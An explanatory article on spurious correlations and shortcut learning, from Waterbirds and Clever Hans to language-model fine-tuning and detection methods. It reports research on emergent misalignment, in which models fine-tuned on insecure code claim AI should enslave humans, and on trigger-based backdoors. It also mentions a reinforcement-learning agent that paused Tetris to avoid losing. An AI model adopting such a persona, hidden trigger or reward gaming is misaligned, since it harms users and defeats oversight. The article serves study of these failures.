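# Spurious correlations in training data, and what data curation can and cannot fix

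## What a spurious correlation is and how it shows in a model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right output that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that learns this link will behave oddly where it doesn't hold. In one harmless example, Tülu 3, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1, tends to end its solutions to maths questions in two numbered parts with "I hope it is correct", which has no bearing on the maths. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the model does this because the example answers to such questions in its training data ended the same way.

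*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024), a survey of the field, mentions models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from production speed, although quality depended on the forces on the metal.

### Birds and backgrounds

The field's standard small example is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing photographs of birds on photographs of scenes. A model has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most of the waterbirds appear on water and most of the landbirds on land, with a few exceptions.

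Features of the bird itself, such as its shape, determine the right answer, so they are core features. The background is a spurious feature because it usually correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it. If a model decides by the background, its decision rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" as a single name for a fault that researchers had been studying under several names, including "dataset bias".

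A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are counterexamples, because the background is not the usual one for the label. Counterexamples are scarce in the Waterbirds training set, where 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a model $f$ and groups $g$ it is

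$$\min_g \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\big),$$

whereas the ordinary average lets each group count in proportion to its size. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the usual way, it labelled 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group. They repeated the exercise on portraits of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the person's gender was the spurious feature. There the average was 94.8% and the worst group 41.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Both networks had got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right in every group, counterexamples included, so the training scores gave no hint of trouble.

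The average hides the gap because those 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures. In a test set with the same mix, a model could mislabel every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

What counts as spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is between the target and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If a model were meant to name the habitat in the picture, the background would be the core feature, and a model that relied on the bird would be taking a shortcut. So nobody can tell which correlations are spurious from the data alone, without knowing what the model is for.

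Definitions also differ on whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the spurious feature occur with more than one label, so the data must contain counterexamples. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be spurious even if the data contain no exception to it. Their wider definition suits anyone who has to repair a model, because it includes the hardest case. If every waterbird in the training data stood on water and every landbird on land, no training example would show whether the label depends on the bird's shape or on the background.

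### The horse

One of the older names for the fault, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo looked for trickery and correctly concluded that there was none.

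In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested where the horse got his answers. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them and asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. His cue therefore came from the people around him. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and two out of 35 when he certainly could not.

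The cue was a head movement so small that the questioners did not know they were making it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they jerked their heads slightly upwards, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Hans also started tapping whenever Pfungst bent down to write a note.

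In the bird example's terms, the question was the core feature and the head movement was the spurious one. The two always agreed at von Osten's exhibitions because the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst's trials in which the questioner did not know the answer were counterexamples, and his false signals were more direct ones.

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a test that only partly separates the spurious feature from the core feature. The trials with Hans show how this can happen. Von Osten had first supplied a smaller pair of blinders, and with these it was often impossible to tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Of 108 trials, 39 were doubtful in this way, and Hans answered 72% of them correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, so Hans appeared to be right in about half of his "blind" trials, and it looked as if he could answer without seeing anyone.

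Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the horse's name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, and the name is still used. The survey by Steinmann and colleagues credits them with finding that such classifiers had relied on tags that photographers embed in their pictures. Haynes and colleagues did a medical version of the blinders test. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, they covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some models still classified COVID-19 as well as before. With the core feature hidden and the rest of the image unchanged, those scores had to come from something other than the lungs.

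### Regular failures that look random

People who run into a shortcut tend to find the model unpredictable, and they are right in the sense that its test score gave no reason to expect the failure. Developers usually test a model on a random portion of their data that they kept out of training, so the test data have the same mix as the training data. A rule based on background and a rule based on shape give the same answer on nearly every test picture, so a high score is no evidence that the model uses one rather than the other. The model then fails after release, when users give it the rare combinations of shape and background.

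Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect in a toy example by training a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape. At least three rules would have worked on the pictures with the same layout: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data could show which rule the network had learned.

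The same failures are predictable to someone who knows the spurious feature. If they know that the bird classifier relies on backgrounds, they can say in advance which pictures it is likely to misclassify. They won't be right about every picture, because the Waterbirds network still got 60% of its worst group right and so was evidently using more than the background. But they will know where the errors cluster, which is enough to build a test.

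Whether a model looks erratic therefore depends very much on what the observer knows. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model whose training data are not public, whether 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, twenty times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Can 2+5=7?". They could find no clear pattern of syntax or formatting that separated the wordings that got different answers. Some feature of the prompt presumably does separate them, but the behaviour looks arbitrary until someone identifies it. With Tülu 3, the same researchers could search the training data, and what they found explained the effect of the closing phrase.

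### Where the correlations come from

Spurious correlations get into training data by at least four routes.

Spurious correlations can come from how people sample examples. Most photographs of cows show them on grassland, so grass predicts "cow", and a classifier that has learned this fails on a cow standing on a beach, as Geirhos and colleagues recount. Spurious correlations can also come from labelling. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, paid contributors tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" in the contradictory sentences, so a negation word alone predicts the label, as Sagawa and colleagues describe.

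A correlation can also arise when someone combines datasets that were harmless separately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays pooled from several hospitals. It learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Finally, a correlation can arise when developers train a model on its own outputs. If a model overuses a word, as OpenAI's models did with "goblins", the word also appears too often in its answers, and training on those answers reinforces the overuse.

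Steinmann and colleagues classify spurious correlations differently, by whether they exist in the world (world-induced) or only in the dataset (sampling-induced). Most cows really do stand on grass, so even a perfectly random sample of the world's cows would show the correlation. The link between metal tokens and pneumonia exists only because of how someone put the collection together. More careful sampling can remove a sampling-induced correlation, but to counter a world-induced one the curator has to distort the sample on purpose, for example by seeking out cows on beaches. Making the dataset larger is not enough to fix either kind, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases.

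Some attackers plant spurious correlations deliberately. They can add a few training images that carry a small coloured patch and a false label, so that the trained model assigns that label to any image with the patch. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

### Language models and the stages of their training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After this stage, the model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, trains it to do so.

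Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Tülu 3's developers used about 940,000 such prompts. Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a procedure scores them, and training increases the score, which is called the reward signal. For maths problems, the procedure can simply check the final answer.

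Spurious correlations can enter at any stage of training, in different forms. In SFT, a feature of the prompt correlates with a feature of the response, as with two-part questions and the closing phrase. In preference training, if the better responses also tend to be longer, the model can learn to favour length. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn any behaviour that raises the score without doing the task. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

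Later training stages do not reliably remove habits that a model learned in earlier ones. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and tracked several habits the model had learned in SFT, such as giving very short answers to questions in Malay. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but they generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

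They also point out that with language models, unlike bird classifiers, often nobody has written down the core feature, the one that should trigger the behaviour. Each bird picture has a correct answer, but SFT data show that a behaviour should occur, in refusals or computer code for example, and rarely show where it should stop. Developers also assemble the data from many separate datasets, each with its own purpose, and may never examine the whole.

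Data curation means deliberately choosing, removing, weighting, adding or rewriting training examples. Anyone who uses it to correct a behaviour needs at least a guess about which examples are responsible. A behaviour can be explained in two different ways. An explanation by data identifies the training examples that led to it, which in Tülu 3's case were the two-part problems whose answers ended with "I hope it is correct". An explanation by mechanism identifies the features and internal steps that the trained model uses to get from a two-part problem to that phrase.

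## Why training settles on the wrong feature

A network trained on Waterbirds relies on the background, even though only the bird predicts the label correctly for every training picture. The explanation starts with the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### What average error rewards

A model's parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers that determine its output. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is on one example. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

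$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\theta; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss on the training examples, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Each example consists of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and nothing marks the bird in a photo as the core feature or the background as a spurious one. If using the background lowers the average loss, training moves the model towards using it.

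In this average, too, each group counts in proportion to its size. When Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, they put 95% of each type of bird on its usual background and 5% on the other. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making models robust when nobody has labelled the groups, lists the training counts that resulted:

| Group | Training pictures | Weight in the average | "Water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
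| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

The rule "water means waterbird" is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%, and wrong on every picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A model that goes from guessing to this rule has made most of the possible improvement in its average performance. From there, an improvement on waterbirds on land affects the average about a sixtieth as much as the same improvement on landbirds on land.

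Sagawa and colleagues averaged test accuracy over the four groups, weighting each group by its share of the training data. Their ordinary network's average of 97.3% can therefore be compared with the background rule's 95%, and it is only 2.3 points higher.

A model that classified pictures by the bird would get 100%, so average loss does not favour the background rule over the correct one. But a large network can also fit the training data perfectly by using the background for the 4,555 usual pictures and memorising the other 240. The training loss therefore hardly distinguishes this solution from the correct rule.

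Sagawa and colleagues got similar results. Their network classified every training picture correctly but misclassified 40% of its worst group in the test. When they stopped training early, before the network had fitted the exceptions, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% of the pure background rule. A strong penalty on large parameters, which also keeps a network from fitting everything, gave 95.7% and 21.3%.

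### Why the simpler feature comes first

Networks learn by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. This process tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. The bias usually helps, because simple rules often hold up better on new data.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If one class always has high values of the feature and the other always has low values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

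They then made pictures in which either of two features identified the class. In one class, a handwritten 0 stood above a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 stood above a truck. After training networks on these pictures, they replaced one half of each picture with the same half of a random picture. Replacing the vehicles changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence, but replacing the digits reduced them to guessing. Four standard types of network behaved this way, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

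Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the networks relied on the simple feature and ignored the rest. They then changed the data so that the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they had fitted many of the examples the simple feature got wrong without learning the complex features that would have explained them, much as the Waterbirds network had. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and got everything right.

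Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small network with two useful inputs. The simple input is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The complex input is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. At the start of training, every example pushes the weight on the simple input in the same direction. The examples at −1 and +1 on the complex input push its weight in opposite directions and roughly cancel. The weight on the simple input therefore grows while the other hardly changes, and soon the network can classify every example using the simple input alone.

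It is less certain how far this explains what models learn from real photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that experiments of this kind used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple. Water is plausibly easier to recognise than the shape of a duck, but their experiments don't measure that.

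Simplicity bias can also do harm where there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can make a model less accurate on one group just because that group is harder to learn, even when the data has equal numbers of examples from each group.

### How a learned feature starves the others

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that once a network has learned the background, it doesn't go on to learn the bird as well because too little error is left to learn from.

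Take a label $y$ of −1 or +1 and a network output $f(x)$, whose sign is the network's answer and whose size is its confidence. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. The strength with which an example pushes on the output during training is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y f(x)}}$$

At the start, $f(x)$ is near 0 and every example pushes it with a strength of about 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns the background, and this alone brings $y f(x)$ to 5 on the 4,555 usual pictures. Each of them then pushes with a strength of about 0.007, roughly 75 times less. These pictures hold most of the information about what the two types of bird look like, but they now contribute very little to what the network learns. The 240 exceptions still push hard, but a large network can memorise them instead of learning to tell the birds apart.

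Pezeshki and colleagues define the effect by a derivative. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that making $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to $j$. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of a very wide network.

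Their smallest experiment used two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking half-moons. When no straight line could separate the moons, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could barely separate the classes. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate and drew a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the common remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

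The same paper also reports results on the celebrity portraits, in which gender is the spurious feature for hair colour. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% in the worst group. Penalising large outputs, which keeps the dominant feature from growing so strong that the error disappears, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. This is good evidence for starvation because only the loss changed, not the training pictures, although four settings of the penalty were tuned for this task.

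Their test with coloured digits is less clear evidence of starvation. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. In training, colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time, while deliberate noise in the labels meant that the digit's shape could predict them at most 75% of the time. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on test data in which the link between colour and label was mostly reversed. Any method that minimises average error would favour colour here, with or without starvation.

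The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, and with the digits blanked out it did as badly as the ordinary network. But it had also learned the shapes, and it scored 68.4% when it had both. Pezeshki and colleagues compare ordinary training to studying a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but a learner who can follow them makes no more mistakes and so never has to learn chess.

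A feature can get this head start by being common as well as by being simple. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The head start can also differ from one example to the next. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) found that a network learns a shortcut mainly from a small fraction of the examples containing the spurious feature, those whose core feature is hard to learn. When the easiest examples contained the spurious feature, the trained network made almost no mistakes because of it, but the rate of such mistakes was close to 100% when the hardest examples contained it. This fits the starvation account, since a network that quickly learns to recognize an easy bird has little error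 left on that picture for the background to reduce.

### Shortcuts without a simpler feature

Simplicity bias explains reliance on a spurious feature only when that feature is easier to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where it has no such advantage. The core feature predicts the label perfectly with a straight decision boundary, while the spurious feature is right only most of the time. Models still learned to use the spurious feature, which Nagarajan et al. traced to two kinds of imbalance in the data.

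They call one of them geometric skew. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and goes by the sign of the total:

$$h(x) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{core}} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}\, x_{\text{sp}} + b$$

Here $x_{\text{sp}}$ is the background, coded as −1 or +1. Under some conditions, gradient descent moves such a classifier towards the smallest weights that put every training example on the right side of the decision boundary by a margin of at least 1. On pictures of digits and everyday objects, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights have to be larger when there are more training examples. They suspect this is because a larger set includes more hard cases.

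In terms of the birds, a classifier that uses only the shape needs weights large enough for all 4,795 pictures. If it puts some weight on the background, the background takes care of the 4,555 usual pictures and the shape weights only have to handle 240. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so training tends towards it. Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that

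$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the exceptions are as demanding as the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the background gets no positive weight. If $r$ is 1/25, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the total by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies a picture it had got right by a margin of 1.

The argument is about linear classifiers, but the researchers saw similar failures in deep networks. They drew a coloured line on pictures of everyday objects and linked its colour to the label in training only. A standard image network lost about 10% or more of its accuracy when the link no longer held. In another case, most of their cat and dog pictures were bluish and the rest greenish, with no link between colour and animal. Accuracy still fell by some 20% on all-green test pictures. They found that the label was correlated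 with a difference between colour channels too subtle to notice by eye.

The other imbalance, statistical skew, comes from the number of examples. Suppose the core feature and the background are each either −1 or +1, and the background agrees with the label in a proportion $p$ of the examples. On this data the smallest weights don't use the background, so there is no geometric skew. But the first steps of gradient descent push each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. This average agreement is 1 for the core feature and $2p - 1$ for the background, or 0.9 if $p$ is 95%, so the background weight starts out nearly as large as the core weight.

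Later steps correct this very slowly, because the loss falls and the pushes get weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that after training for a time $t$, the background's share of the output relative to the core feature's is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

and that it shrinks no faster than $1/\ln t$. With a logarithm in the denominator, halving this ratio means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

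To show this in real networks, they needed data with statistical skew and no geometric skew. They made two copies of every picture, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating an example changes how often the network trains on it but not where it lies, so the geometry stayed the same. The network trained on the ten-to-one set relied more on the spurious feature than the one trained on equal numbers of each copy.

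Accidental duplicates can strengthen a shortcut without adding any new example of it. Repeating the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land to rebalance the data would reduce the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, because reducing the geometric skew requires new pictures of waterbirds on land. Nagarajan and colleagues leave open whether a single remedy can work for every mechanism.

### Phrasings, formats and speakers

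Supervised fine-tuning of a language model also minimises an average loss. The loss on an example is $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response it should get, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that response. Using any feature of the prompt that helps to predict the response therefore lowers the loss, whether or not the developers intended the model to use it.

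In text, the spurious feature can be a single word, such as "never", which tends to appear in contradictory sentences. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to spot contradictions, it scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% in its worst group. The spurious feature can also be a format, such as the two-part questions that led Tülu 3 to write "I hope it is correct", or something the text never states, such as what sort of speaker would have written the responses.

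Fine-tuning data also rarely show where a behaviour should stop. A developer who wants comparisons in table form might add a thousand requests for comparisons, each answered with a table. The rules "use a table for comparisons" and "always use a table" both fit all thousand examples, and "use a table when the prompt names two products" may fit them equally well. If the model gives the example responses the same probability under each rule, the average loss is identical.

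Ye and colleagues call such data underspecified, because several hypotheses describe them equally well. How the model responds to a request for a poem then depends on its earlier training and on which rule gradient descent reaches first. Ruling out "always use a table" requires prompts answered without one. The rule about products can be ruled out only with prompts that name two products and ask for something other than a comparison. A developer who hasn't thought of that rule has no reason to add such prompts.

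### Insecure code and an implied speaker

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour that spread too far. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without any comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

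But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband consider hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

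Betley and colleagues trained three control models. One learned from secure code, another from examples of complying with harmful requests, and the third from the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. None of them became broadly misaligned in the same way. Since the third control used the same code, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the examples imply matters, as well as their content.

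A further experiment makes the implied-speaker explanation more plausible. The researchers had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers, which often included ones with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers generated without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

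When the training data did mark a boundary, the misalignment stayed within it. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the team's earlier paper, reports that models trained to write insecure code after a certain trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Because the boundary was the trigger rather than the subject of coding, the misalignment still spread to other subjects.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, read the effect as a shortcut. Think of the model as able to answer in many personas, such as a teacher or a security engineer. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a sum over personas $p$:

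$$P_{\theta_{FT}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p, \theta_{FT})\, P(p \mid x, \theta_{FT})$$

Here $\theta_{FT}$ stands for the parameters after fine-tuning. The first factor is what the model would write as a given persona, and the second is how likely it is to adopt that persona for the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the persona depends on the context, so a child's question leads the model to answer as a teacher.

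Every example in the insecure-code data pairs the task of writing vulnerable code with the persona of someone who hides the flaw. Both come from the intent of whoever assembled the data. Because the two always appear together, fine-tuning teaches the skill and also makes the malicious persona more likely on every prompt. As a rough illustration, if this persona always gave misaligned answers and no other persona did, a 20% rate of misaligned answers would mean that the model adopted it a fifth of the time.

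The formula is true of any model, however one divides up its personas, so it isn't evidence by itself. But the claim that fine-tuning mostly changes the second factor can be tested. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point to the teaching control, where the code is the same and the implied persona is a helpful one. But that control also changed the request. The original model might well have written vulnerable code for someone who asked for it, in which case training on those examples would have changed it less. Results from their training method, GRASP, support the claim better. GRASP blocks the strongest shared direction of change during fine-tuning, and it removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model while keeping 98% of what that model had gained on the task. So the misalignment depended on something separable from the coding skill, though not necessarily a persona.

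This is one of several interpretations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival one, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. In that case the model doesn't have to learn a persona, because the harmful behaviour was there before the safety training and comes back when that training wears off. Betley and colleagues tested a related idea on a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. Erosion can't explain this result, because the base model had no safety training, but it may still add to the effect in assistants.

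Another explanation is closer to simplicity bias. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), Intelligibberish's blog summary of the research, reports that being harmful in general gives a lower loss than being harmful only in the narrow task, and that it survives disturbances to the model better. If so, the behaviour would spread because the general solution is easier to reach, whatever the intent behind the data. The two explanations are compatible, since the general solution may be a malicious persona.

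## Finding the odd behaviour and the correlation behind it

Someone who suspects a shortcut can look in the trained model for behaviour that doesn't fit the task, or in the dataset for features that predict the label but shouldn't.

After a user complains, it is better to start by examining the model. Outsiders can only start there when the developer keeps the training data secret, as Anthropic does for Claude. Any behaviour found this way is something the model actually does. Before training, it is better to start with the dataset, because a correction then requires work only on the data. Examining the dataset also helps when the test data have the same mix as the training data, because the model's scores then don't reveal the problem. But a large dataset contains many correlations, and a model may not use some of them.

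### Testing within subgroups

To check whether a trained model relies on a suspected feature, a tester can sort the test examples by that feature and score each subgroup separately. Every example in a subgroup has the same value for the feature, so a model that relies on the feature alone can do no better than guess within that subgroup. Worst-group accuracy is a test of this kind that also sorts the examples by label.

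In cancer pathology, for example, some models use microscope images of a tumour to predict whether it has a mutation in the BRAF gene, which otherwise requires a molecular test. That mutation often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, so a model could learn to recognise MSI instead.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 100 have MSI. The BRAF mutation is present in 60 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. A model that detects MSI perfectly but cannot detect the BRAF mutation would flag 57% of the mutated tumours and only 4% of the rest. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. This model's AUC for BRAF would be 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. Within either group alone, with or without MSI, its AUC would be exactly 0.5.

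Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and their colleagues ran this test on real models in a study that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2026. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Several models were accurate overall, but accuracy often dropped substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who were alike in a related feature, such as tumour grade, total number of mutations or the state of another gene. For example, models that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer did worse once the researchers sorted the cases by other molecular features linked to MSI.

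The researchers also compared the models with a simple baseline, the grade that pathologists already give tumours based on how abnormal they look. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that predictions from the grade alone reached about 75%, against just over 80% for the deep learning systems on certain tasks. Most of what looked like molecular insight on those tasks was therefore available from the grade already in the patient's file. This comparison takes little work and helps in interpreting the headline score even before anyone sorts the patients.

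A drop within subgroups does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, though. High-grade tumours may simply be harder to tell apart, in which case a model that used only the right signal would also do worse among them. Small subgroups also give noisy scores. The test only works for features that somebody has thought of and recorded, so nobody can sort the images by microscope if the hospital never noted which one it used.

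### Changing only the suspected feature

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature in an example, leave everything else alone and check whether the model's answer changes. The edited example is called a counterfactual. This test avoids the problem of harder subgroups because each example is compared with an edited version of itself. Changing only the suspected feature is difficult, especially in text, where removing a word can change the meaning.

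Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the procedure for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on this task.

The method starts by having a language model, GPT-4o, read batches of training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. The model has to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. This produced 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 examples, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

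Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label, and these patterns must pass again on held-out examples. An odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is linked to a label. For negation words and contradiction it was 2.86, so the odds that a pair was a contradiction were almost three times as high when the second sentence contained a negation word. The final list had ten patterns.

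After finding a pattern in the data, the method checks whether the model behaves as if it used that pattern. It does this with counterexamples, which are pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the model labels these "contradiction" more often than it does when the negation word is absent, the method moves the pattern on to the editing step.

For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The pattern's own line of code confirms that it has gone. A second model from a different company, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its failed attempts. The method then measures how the probability of the associated label $y_k$ changes from the original text $x$ to the edited text $x'$:

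$$\Delta p = P_\theta(y_k \mid x') - P_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

The pattern counts as a real influence on the model if this change is negative on average, is larger than 3 percentage points and passes a significance test. Some of the results, with the change in percentage points for BERT:

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both models |
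| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both models |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both models |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

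Nine of the ten patterns passed the test on BERT and six passed on RoBERTa, and each pattern's result was the same in all three training runs of each model. Both models had learned from the same dataset, so no one could have learned from the data alone that three of the patterns influenced only BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar lesson from the last row, where the strongest correlation in the data failed the test on both models. That case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average change was about as large as for negation words and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

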